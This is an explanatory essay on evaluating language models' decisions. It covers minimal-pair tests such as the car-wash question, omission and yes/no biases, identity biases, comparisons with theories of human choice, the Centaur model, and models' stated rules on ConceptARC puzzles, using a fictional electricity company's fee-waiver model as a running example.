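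These figures concern a single question and come from a blog post by a company that sells a remedy for such failures. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that some people on social media objected that the question was unclear, and that Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. That doesn't explain every failure, since ChatGPT 5.4 answered "walk" in its extended thinking mode in *The Carwash Test*, a series of informal trials.

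The instructions around the question also affect the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short template for reasoning through a problem, and the model correctly chose "drive" in all 100 trials. When the same template was inside two longer prompts of the kind that commercial products use, the model chose "drive" in none of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other. It mentioned that the car had to be there in only two of those six. The electricity company should test its model with the full prompt it intends to use, including the rules about tone, format and data protection.

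### Right answers that ignore the car

A model that answers "drive" may simply be biased towards driving, rather than taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this by also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. That trip doesn't require the car, so a model that still answers "drive" was not basing its answer on the need to bring the car.

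They wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices on this plan. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Human raters had to agree on the right choice in each version before the researchers tested any model. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option (such as driving) when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*₀ the probability that it does so when the constraint is absent. The model's *selectivity* is

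*S* = *p*₁ − *p*₀.

Selectivity is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the constraint and 0 for one that ignores it, however cautious that model is. Selectivity falls when a model misses a constraint that applies (at a rate of 1 − *p*₁) or applies one that doesn't (at a rate of *p*₀). An ordinary benchmark measures only *p*₁. The table gives the results for five of the ten models.

| | Demanding option when the constraint applies | Demanding option when it does not | Selectivity |
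|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed ones that were present, so an ordinary benchmark would have overstated how well each one did. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first on such a benchmark but came fourth on selectivity. Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The raters' score is somewhat too high because the researchers kept only the items on which the raters agreed.

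The models still missed constraints of the car-wash type, where something has to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46 per cent of the time. Irrelevant details, such as a clause about the colour of the couch's cover, hardly altered the models' choices.

Li and colleagues also studied how seven open models weigh the distance against the need for the car. They varied the distance *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

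*s*(*d*) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, *s* would be negative at every distance. Instead it fell as the distance grew, in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop:

*s*₍car wash₎(*d*) ≈ *s*₍coffee₎(*d*) + δ.

The need for the car shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, δ. At short distances, six of the seven models preferred walking strongly enough to outweigh this shift, and they switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, though its curve had the same shape. It barely preferred walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it choose driving. In Opper's test, which used a different prompt, the same model was right only once in ten runs.

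A fee model could work in the same way. The father's death might add a fixed amount in favour of a waiver, while a missing signature might count against it more strongly when the prompt states the rule more firmly. Such a model would handle the daughter's letter correctly under the current wording, but wrongly if the company rewrote the rule in capital letters. To check for this, the company could vary how firmly the rule is worded and see whether the decision changes.

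Obvious remedies did little in these experiments. Three general instructions, such as telling the model to list the conditions that must hold, were each tested on four models. Only one of the twelve results was a statistically reliable improvement, and it raised selectivity by 0.04. A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent place or resource was unavailable. This didn't change DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the ordinary items, but it made the model apply constraints that were absent 31 percentage points more often.

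Another model used to mark the answers can make the same error. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that mentioned the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on items where the constraint was absent. If the electricity company tells a checking model about the signature rule, the model may reject the waivers that common sense requires.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

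*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes numbers that could lead a model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising the problem and declining to plan in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent, and eight models did so in less than 30 per cent.

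These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept requests that had already defeated a strong model. Every plan in the benchmark is impossible, so it cannot show whether a model would also object to workable ones. Its most useful finding is that a model can recognise the problem and still supply a plan, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0 per cent of cases. Models that had gone along with a plan could often state the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it without the surrounding task.

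Models also avoided fewer traps when a request contained more numbers. Letters about late fees are full of dates, account numbers and sums of money, so the company should include test letters in which the crucial fact sits among a dozen numbers. It might also ask the model two questions, first who is entitled to sign and then what to do about the fees. The second prompt would include the first answer, and minimal pairs would show whether the model had used it.

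### Yes, no and doing nothing

Some models favour a particular kind of answer whatever the case. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in a series of experiments. In the first, 285 people from a representative American sample and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people.

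The size of this preference is clearest when the same choice requires action in one version of a case and inaction in another. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both versions. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but on average 99.25 per cent of the time when it required none. Someone who saw only the results from the version without action would have thought the models were extremely altruistic.

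In a second experiment, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas to check whether answers stayed consistent. A third, with 491 people, used situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The figure of 491 comes from the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, which is the same study under another title. The researchers asked about both doing something and not doing it. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no". The four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, and "no" was the favoured answer.

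The electricity company could ask its model "Should we waive this fee?" or "Should we charge this fee?" A model that tends to answer "no" would favour the company with the first wording and the customer with the second. The company should ask both questions about each test letter. If the model answers "no" to both, its decision depends on the wording of the prompt.

Cheung and colleagues traced the two biases to a probable cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version adjusted for use as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version trained only to predict text and one trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither. This suggests that training a model to give answers people like can introduce a bias that people lack, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

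That study used only thirteen dilemmas and models from 2024. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 218 pairs and eight models. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, you are asked whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and you are asked whether you will stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live answers the reverse. Answering "no" both times means leaving events alone, whatever happens to the deer.

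The models answered "no" both times in between 6.3 per cent of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55.0 per cent (Gemma 3 12B). Larger models did so less often than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49.1 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 11.0 per cent at 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite problem, answering "yes" both times in 22.7 per cent of pairs. The researchers' choice of scenarios inflated the rates of double "no" answers. They kept scenarios on which simulated philosophers of different schools disagreed, and on those the eight models averaged about 30 per cent, compared with 17 per cent on a random sample of all the scenarios.

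The deer test also gives the same score to a model that favours the word "no" and one that prefers to leave things alone, because inaction always means answering "no". Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies, so a test needs to separate them. It could add a version in which inaction means "yes", such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

Other evidence suggests that models do not approve of inaction in general. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had judged in earlier studies, and the models, like the people, often judged inaction immoral. Its main analysis kept the original wording of each dilemma, so it does not show how much those judgements would change if the wording did. A model can also condemn inaction when judging what someone else did and still recommend it when asked what to do.

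### Labels, faces and names

The labels on the options can affect a decision. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their moral judgements when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral views do not hold up, because the presentation of the options had affected the results. The fee model's prompt may offer "waive" and "refuse" in that order, so the company should swap them for half of its test letters and average the results. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of how the model decides, but when the model is in service, the prompt will still list them in one order.

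Details about a person are a more serious matter. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models judged people's character from their faces, including in a simulated choice between job candidates. For competence, the only trait with comparable human data, the effect appeared larger in the models than in people. The researchers had told the models to rely on their instincts when unsure, an instruction that an employer would not normally give and that may have strengthened the effect. The result still matters for the electricity company because its signature rule requires photo identification, so a model that reads the scanned documents also receives the customer's face.

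Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes, such as race or sex, in four ethical dilemmas. Over 50,400 trials with nine models, they found significant biases in every model, but the favoured groups differed by model and scenario. The company therefore can't look up which groups its own model is likely to favour. The dilemmas were written for an experiment, and a model may show less bias on a routine letter with a clear answer.

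It isn't always obvious which details should be irrelevant. Sun and Zappala, in *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, ran a mock-jury experiment on three models, varying the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting them. Race should make no difference to the verdict. Many people would let the number of allegations count, and lawyers disagree about what a delay shows. In the fee case, a daughter who waited fourteen months to write might have been careless or grieving. If the company's clerks disagree about that, the delay shouldn't count toward either failure rate until somebody settles the policy.

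### Puzzles that resemble familiar ones

Changing a familiar puzzle can show whether a model solved it or only recognised it. A 2023 paper reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on most of four sets of analogy problems. Mitchell and Lewis scrambled the alphabet in puzzles from one of these sets and also replaced the letters with symbols, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

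Suppose the alphabet runs # % & + ? and the string "# % &" changes to "# % +". The rule is to replace the last symbol with the next one in the alphabet, so "% & +" becomes "% & ?". These variants, too, lowered the GPT models' performance much more than people's, and altered number puzzles and stories mostly did the same. A model that has found the rule could still fail because it loses track of the order of the unfamiliar alphabet. Asking it separately which symbol follows "&" would help to distinguish this from a failure to find the rule.

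IBM describes a similar test, made as a video joke, in which Phil Nguyen told several chatbots that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. The chatbots said he couldn't. He only had to turn the cup over, but the description matched a broken or joke cup more closely than an ordinary cup turned upside down. In the fee case, a similar test would be a letter from a living account holder whom the bank has declared dead by mistake. The letter would contain everything a bereavement letter usually contains, but the account holder could sign for himself.

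Such questions stop being useful once models have learned them. Marina Danilevsky, also at IBM, told the magazine that people could no longer reproduce the car-wash or cup failures at home because models had learned the examples, which were on Reddit. Learning those examples may not help models much with similar questions, since models that Li and colleagues accessed in July 2026 still often chose to walk to the tyre shop. So the company should replace any test letter that it has published or shared with the model's developer.

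### Reading the results

If the model waives the Millers' fees but repeatedly refuses the same waiver to the Adeyemis, its decision depends on the surname. The company can draw that conclusion without knowing how the model works or whether the refusal is wrong. It still needs to change the surname in other letters, since the surname might matter only when the rest of the case is weak.

A yes-or-no decision can hide such an effect. Suppose changing the surname lowers the probability of a waiver from 0.95 to 0.70. If the software picks the more probable answer, both families get their waiver, so the false-change rate doesn't reflect the difference. But for another family with the same surname and a slightly weaker case, the probability would fall below one half and the software would refuse the waiver. The company should compare the probabilities if it can obtain them, and otherwise test with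 borderline letters.

The test can only detect reliance on details that somebody thought to change. The company may test surnames and never discover that the model is stricter with letters that arrive at night. The test can also miss errors if it uses too few letters. If changing the surname in a hundred letters alters no decisions, the model could still wrongly change its decision in about 3 per cent of cases, because a model with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With two thousand bereavement letters a year, that could mean sixty wrong decisions caused by the family's surname.

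Clerks should read the same versions, but each clerk should see only one version of a letter so that nobody notices the change. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* changed single words in short problems and found that people also fail some of these variants. If clerks also miss that the company added the fees in January, the letter probably makes the date hard to notice, and the company should first ask for the date on the form.

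## Tests against theories of how people choose

Minimal pairs can show that a decision depends on the father's death and not on the family's surname, but they reveal less about how the model weighs the death against the missing signature. A model and a clerk could give the same answer to every test letter and still weigh its contents differently. Psychologists' and economists' theories of how people weigh things up usually predict more than the final choice. They predict, for example, how much more a price rise will deter a shopper in one shop than in another. If a model makes the same choices as people but doesn't match these further predictions, it may be reaching those choices in another way, and could choose differently from people in untested cases.

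### Two shoppers and a jar of jam

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models against a theory that Shleifer had developed with other economists. Their running example is a shopper choosing between a standard jar of jam and a fancy one that is better but costs more. She values a jar of quality *q* and price *p* at

*u* = α₁*q* − α₂*p*,

where α₁ and α₂ are the attention she gives to quality and to price. If the fancy jar is better by Δ*q* and dearer by Δ*p*, she buys it when α₁Δ*q* > α₂Δ*p*.

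In the theory, the weights depend on the situation and the shopper sets them in two steps. First she decides what kind of purchase this is by comparing it with purchases she remembers. Some were treats, which the researchers call *hedonic*, and others were staples, which they call *functional*. An organic farm shop reminds her of treats and a convenience store of staples. If *k* is how strongly the setting suggests a treat, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are how often she has bought treats and staples, she classes the jam as a treat when

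*k* > τ(*F*₂ / *F*₁),

where the threshold τ is higher for someone who remembers mostly staples. In the second step, the category directs her attention. Quality gets more weight than price if the jam is a treat (α₁ > α₂), and less if it is a staple.

Another shopper could make the same purchases without the second step. Suppose the fancy jam is 6 points better than the standard one and, on the same scale, 5 points more expensive. Anna gives quality a weight of 7 and price a weight of 3 in the farm shop, and swaps the two weights in the convenience store. Ben always gives both a weight of 5, but he likes fancy things in farm shops, so he adds 22 points to the fancy jam there and subtracts 22 in the convenience store. The table shows the fancy jam's score minus the standard jam's. A shopper buys the fancy jam if the number is positive.

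| | Convenience store, 5 points dearer | Farm shop, 5 points dearer | Convenience store, 12 points dearer | Farm shop, 12 points dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −17 | +27 | −66 | +6 |
| Ben | −17 | +27 | −52 | −8 |

At the lower price, Anna and Ben make the same choices. At the higher price, only Anna buys the fancy jam in the farm shop. Each extra point of price lowers the fancy jam's score with Anna by 7 points in the convenience store but only 3 in the farm shop. With Ben, it lowers the score by 5 in both. To find out which of them a model resembles, an examiner has to vary the price in both settings.

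### What the models did

Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write five versions of each of 100 products, rising in price and quality, and GPT-5.4 to score the quality. The models then chose between neighbouring versions. Most questions opened with a cue from research on shopping, such as browsing a page of staff picks (hedonic) or a comparison page sorted by price (functional). Other pairs of cues contrasted an upgrade with a routine replacement, a gift card with a bank account, a small treat with an ordinary purchase, and thoughts of enjoying the product with thoughts of getting the purchase done. The study used about 140,000 questions: 8,800 basic ones, 88,000 in which the researchers raised the more expensive product's price, up to double, and 44,000 in which they varied its quality.

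They estimated each model's sensitivity to price and to quality with the regression

ℓ = βₕ*H* + βᵣ log *r* + βₕᵣ(*H* × log *r*) + controls.

ℓ measures how strongly the model prefers the more expensive product, on a logarithmic scale. *H* is 1 after a hedonic cue and 0 after a functional one. In the price questions, *r* is the multiple by which the researchers raised the price, and in the quality questions it is the ratio of the two quality scores. The coefficient βₕ measures a general shift towards the more expensive product, like Ben's 22 points. The test depends on βₕᵣ, the change in sensitivity to price or quality between the two kinds of cue, which is zero for Ben. For people, the theory predicts a positive βₕᵣ in both sets of questions, because someone buying a treat minds the price less and cares about quality more.

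All 12 models chose the more expensive product more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, as people did in earlier studies. On average, they chose it more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues could estimate the two sensitivities for ten models, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not give access to the necessary probabilities. Both sensitivities shifted in the human direction in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue, just one did in 62 per cent, and neither did in 12 per cent. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each shift, the expected figures would have been 25, 50 and 25 per cent.

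The models were not choosing at random, however. Under both kinds of cue, they chose a product less often when its price was higher and more often when its quality was higher. They also behaved much as the theory's first step predicts. Before an uncued question, the researchers showed them eight examples of other purchases. The models chose the more expensive option 49 per cent of the time on average when all eight examples were functional, and 74 per cent when all eight were hedonic. Cues had most effect on products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious staples, and on choices about which a model was otherwise unsure. A fixed bonus like Ben's would not produce that last pattern, so the models do not match him either.

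The theory attributes people's sensitivity to context partly to limited attention, so one might expect more capable models to be less easily swayed. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less swayed than the two smallest, but the largest of three Gemma 3 models was about three times as swayed as the smallest. Step-by-step reasoning made two of the Qwen models more susceptible. It produced the human pattern of sensitivities in all four only when combined with the cue that practically told them what to think about.

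No people answered these questions. Sun and colleagues took the human side of the comparison from the theory and from earlier experiments, which they list as a limitation. They conclude that models and people have distinct decision mechanisms, but the data show only that the models depart from the theory. People who read the same one-line cues, written by Claude, might depart from it too, perhaps only with some cues. Asking a few hundred people a sample of the questions would show how much models and people actually differ.

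The electricity company could run a small version of the experiment with both its model and its clerks. The cue would be the opening line of the instructions, which could ask the reader either to help customers or to protect the company's revenue. The revenue version will probably reduce the number of waivers. The company could also vary the length of the delay under both versions to see whether the revenue version changes how heavily each extra month counts against a family.

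### Gambling tasks with people and models

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested people and models on the same three tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues recruited 360 people, with an average age of 19, at two universities in China and assigned 120 to each task. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer ones.

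In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws 80 cards from four decks. Two decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, which the player has to discover from experience. All five models did better than people. By the last ten rounds, people and models both drew mostly from the two good decks, which were worth the same in the long run. People drew from these two about equally, while each model favoured one. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the deck with rarer penalties, and the other two models preferred the deck with smaller, more frequent ones.

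Li and colleagues then fitted a standard mathematical model of learning to the choices. It keeps a running value for each deck, updates it after every card, and tends to draw from the deck with the highest value. Its parameters describe how the player learns from past results, how strongly the player reacts to outcomes, how much more a loss counts than a gain, and how consistently the player picks the highest-valued deck. The language models had higher learning rates than people, reacted more strongly to outcomes and chose more consistently. All except GPT-4o were also more averse to losses. One reason for the higher learning rates may be that each prompt listed the model's earlier choices and their results, whereas people had to remember theirs.

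The Cambridge Gambling Task involves no learning. A coin is hidden under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player guesses the colour and bets between 5 and 95 per cent of her points. The models nearly always picked the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was close to even. People bet little when the odds were poor and much more when they were good, while the models adjusted their bets far less. Two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90 per cent whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

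By the study's standard those two models were close to perfect, because the largest bet on the likelier colour gives the highest expected score. If a player has 100 points and six of the ten boxes are the colour she bets on, a 95 per cent bet leaves her with 195 points or 5, an average of 119. A 25 per cent bet leaves her with 125 or 75, an average of 105. But if she bets the same percentage twice, winning once and losing once leaves her with less than 10 points at 95 per cent and almost 94 at 25 per cent. Caution at poor odds therefore makes sense for anyone who couldn't recover from losing nearly everything. A company can absorb a bad decision as long as the average is good, but the household affected by that decision may not be able to.

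The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task measures how well players adapt when a hidden rule changes without notice. Four of the five models outperformed people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, matched them. The four models' most common error was sticking to the old rule, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors unrelated to it. The four models' errors would therefore tend to cluster just after a rule change, whereas a reviewer used to human errors would expect them to be scattered.

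### Causes that nobody mentioned

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 undergraduates on problems in which either of two independent causes could produce the same effect. At the fee desk, a frozen bank account and a postal strike might each cause a missed payment. Both groups read stories involving such causes, set in weather, economics or society, and judged how likely one event was given the others.

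The stories gave no probabilities, so there were no correct answers to score. Instead, Dettki and colleagues fitted each set of judgments with a causal Bayesian network, a small model that derives all the probabilities from a few assumptions about causes. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent, the probability of the effect is

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*₁*C*₁)(1 − *m*₂*C*₂),

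where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two causes and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Someone who assumes strengths of 0.8 and a *b* of 0.1 expects a missed payment 10 per cent of the time when neither cause is present, 82 per cent of the time with one and 96 per cent with both. Someone who takes the story as complete sets the strengths to 1 and *b* to 0. She expects a missed payment whenever either cause is present, and never otherwise.

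The formula fitted most models' judgments well, but the fitted values differed from people's. Subtracting *b* from the average strength gives a score that is higher the more literally a reader takes the story. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the maximum of 1. People gave more weight to causes that the story didn't mention.

The models also avoided two well-known human mistakes. If a payment is missing and we learn of a postal strike, a frozen account becomes less likely, since the strike already explains what happened. Psychologists call this *explaining away*, and the study measured it as

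P(*C*₁ | effect, no *C*₂) − P(*C*₁ | effect, *C*₂).

The figure for people was about 0.1, well below the figures for most models. Unlike most models, people also changed their estimate of one cause when they learned about the other, before they knew whether the effect had occurred, even though the stories described the causes as independent.

A company that looked only at agreement would have missed all this, because models' judgments correlated with people's at up to about 0.85 when the models reasoned step by step. Yet if a customer's bank account was open and his post arrived on time, a person would wonder whether he had been in hospital, while a model that reasoned literally might conclude that he had no excuse.

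The prompts didn't specify whether other causes were possible, which may explain some of the gap. A model may have treated the story as a textbook exercise in which only the stated facts count, and it might not read a fee letter that way. The study also covered only one arrangement of causes. The company could check by testing its model on letters that give a good reason for late payment that its guidance doesn't list.

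### A model trained on human choices

Developers train chatbots to give useful answers rather than to choose as people do, so some of these differences might disappear with different training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training and had Centaur predict each choice those people made from everything the person had seen and done up to then.

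The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64 per cent for Centaur and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did on task variants it had not trained on, including a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. The same was true for logical reasoning, which the researchers had excluded from its training.

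Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and report that its internal activity came to match brain scans more closely. Many psychologists objected. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report from Science (2025), a group including Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it.

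*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses two slot machines to illustrate the difference between predicting choices and capturing the process behind them. Suppose a player uses the left machine for 55 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and uses the right one for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule made the choices itself, starting on the left machine, it would never switch, because it doesn't take wins or losses into account.

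When Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly after the machines swapped payouts, and in some runs it did not adapt at all. The original Llama switched more convincingly, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The comparison here was with a simulated learner, not with people. Another task used real participants, who explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had found that when Centaur played the same task, its scores and level of exploration resembled people's. The two teams summarised the behaviour differently, and a model can resemble people on one summary but not the other.

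A second criticism concerns how Centaur uses the text it is given. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models. If it had obeyed the order, it should not have been able to. But it did worse than with the proper instructions, and it could still partly work out the task from the description of what each person had seen and done. When only the choices remained, it beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

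In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) separated these sources of information more carefully, using smaller models trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each experiment but blanked out what the participants saw and what results they got. This removed 75.7 per cent of the models' gains from training and left them worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore can't explain the models' success, which counts against the simplest version of the shortcut theory. Oh and Gobet present such models as a way to estimate how predictable people's choices are, not as theories of how people think.

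That estimate holds mainly for familiar experiments. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models predicted people's behavior better than the best untrained model on experiments like those in their training, but only three did so on 18 new ones. Larger models transferred better, and Centaur is five times the size of their largest, so it may do better on new tasks than their models did.

A language model may not need training on human choices to match them well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described the spaceship task's reward structure to other language models, without training them on people's choices, and obtained a fit close to Centaur's. They estimated probabilities by sampling answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy*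 for inferring that a machine uses the human process because its results match people's.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a system like Centaur could learn almost any regular behaviour, including behaviour no human would show, such as remembering long lists better than short ones. A theory of memory rules out such behaviour. They also point out that people took part in the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur read a written description. Nobody had tested whether people would respond the same way to the written version.

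If the electricity company trained a model on its clerks' past decisions, the model could learn to match them by relying on a cue in the files, such as a separate code for deserving requests. It would then have no basis for deciding a request from a new customer in the hospital whose file lacked that cue.

### When a different process matters

The human process is not necessarily the right one. There is no obvious reason why a jar's price should matter less in a farm shop than elsewhere, and a model that gave price the same weight in both places would be more consistent than the people the theory describes. Likewise, a model that properly explains away, treating one cause as less likely once another is found, is a better guide to why a payment went missing than a clerk who blames both the bank and the post. A process unlike the human one does no harm where a track record is enough to justify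 trust, as when a model checks the name on a death certificate.

The risk is greater where the company relies on people to interpret its guidance in a way it hasn't written down. The guidance might say that clerks may waive a fee after a bank error or a postal strike. Clerks take these as examples of trouble that wasn't the customer's fault, but a model that reads the guidance literally may take them as the complete list. Both readings lead to the same decision on every letter about a bank error or a postal strike, so years of such letters would not reveal the difference.

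With a theory of the difference, the company can work out which letters to write. The useful test for the shoppers was a jar 12 points more expensive, and for the guidance it is a letter from a customer whose house flooded. If clerks waive that customer's fee and the model refuses, the company learns something it would not have found out from more letters about postal strikes. It still has to decide which decision is right, because it may have meant the list to be complete.

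## Evidence from stated reasons and internal activity

The company could also ask the model whether it treats the list of bank errors and postal strikes as complete. A manager who asked a clerk the same question would usually believe the reply. The model will also give a clear answer, but that answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model decides. Researchers have checked such answers in several ways, and some have measured what happens inside a model while it works on a problem.

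### Puzzles that ask for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the rule behind each of their answers to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, and compared the rules with people's. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The designers made the puzzles easy for people and built each one around a simple idea, such as inside and outside.

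The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. People saw the grids as pictures, but in the main test the models received them as rows of digits, with 1 for blue, 4 for yellow, 7 for orange and so on. The digits were labels whose order had no meaning.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule fits the examples and uses the idea the designers intended. A *correct-unintended* rule also fits the examples but relies on a different pattern in them. An *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples.

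In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. In a row of blue, yellow and orange, coded as 1, 4 and 7, this gives yellow, the middle colour. If blue and yellow swap places, the middle colour is blue, but the rule still gives yellow. Claude's rule fitted the puzzle's examples and produced the right answer, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended.

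Working from digits, o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 73.0 per cent for people. When it could also write and run short programs, it solved 75.6 per cent. The table gives percentages for this second setting because it is the only one in which the researchers classified the rules of all three models. The last two columns show the success rate after each kind of rule, calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

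| | Puzzles solved | Share of solved puzzles with the intended rule | Success after an intended rule | Success after an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 96 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 95 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 77 | 36 |
| People | 73.0 | 91.1 | no data | no data |

More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. An unintended rule fits every example in its puzzle, but when o3 and Gemini gave such a rule, they solved the new grid only a little over half the time. Some of these failures result from the scoring, because the official answer to each puzzle is whatever the intended rule produces. But the company faces the same risk, because a shortcut that fits its archive may fail on a new letter.

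The human figure is uncertain because the original experimenters collected rules only for puzzles that people had solved, and nearly a fifth of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of the unclear rules were unintended, the human share would fall from 91 to 74 per cent, about the same as the models'. People also couldn't have used the colour codes, since they never saw them. Beger and colleagues accept that people who worked from digits might take similar shortcuts. But they dispute the claim that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction, and the models' unintended rules are good evidence against that claim even if people would have used similar ones.

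Classifying rules takes judgement. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8 per cent. When each model tried a sample of 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell in the same class every time for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles. One stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model will approach the same case on another run. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, which did not test the replacements.

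The models scored much lower when the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits. The best score was o3's 29.2 per cent, which it reached only with the help of programs that analysed the image. But o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles. Gemini gave it for 23.5 per cent and solved 5.8 per cent. The models often got the size of a grid wrong or put a shape slightly out of place, so they could give a wrong answer even when they had found the right rule.

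Here the score understated the ability the puzzles were designed to measure, whereas with digits it had overstated it. The electricity company could run into both problems. If customers send scanned papers, the model may know what a death certificate implies but misread the name on it. The model's stated reason would help the company tell whether it misread the document or misunderstood it, if the reason is true.

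### A reason that matches and a reason that produced the answer

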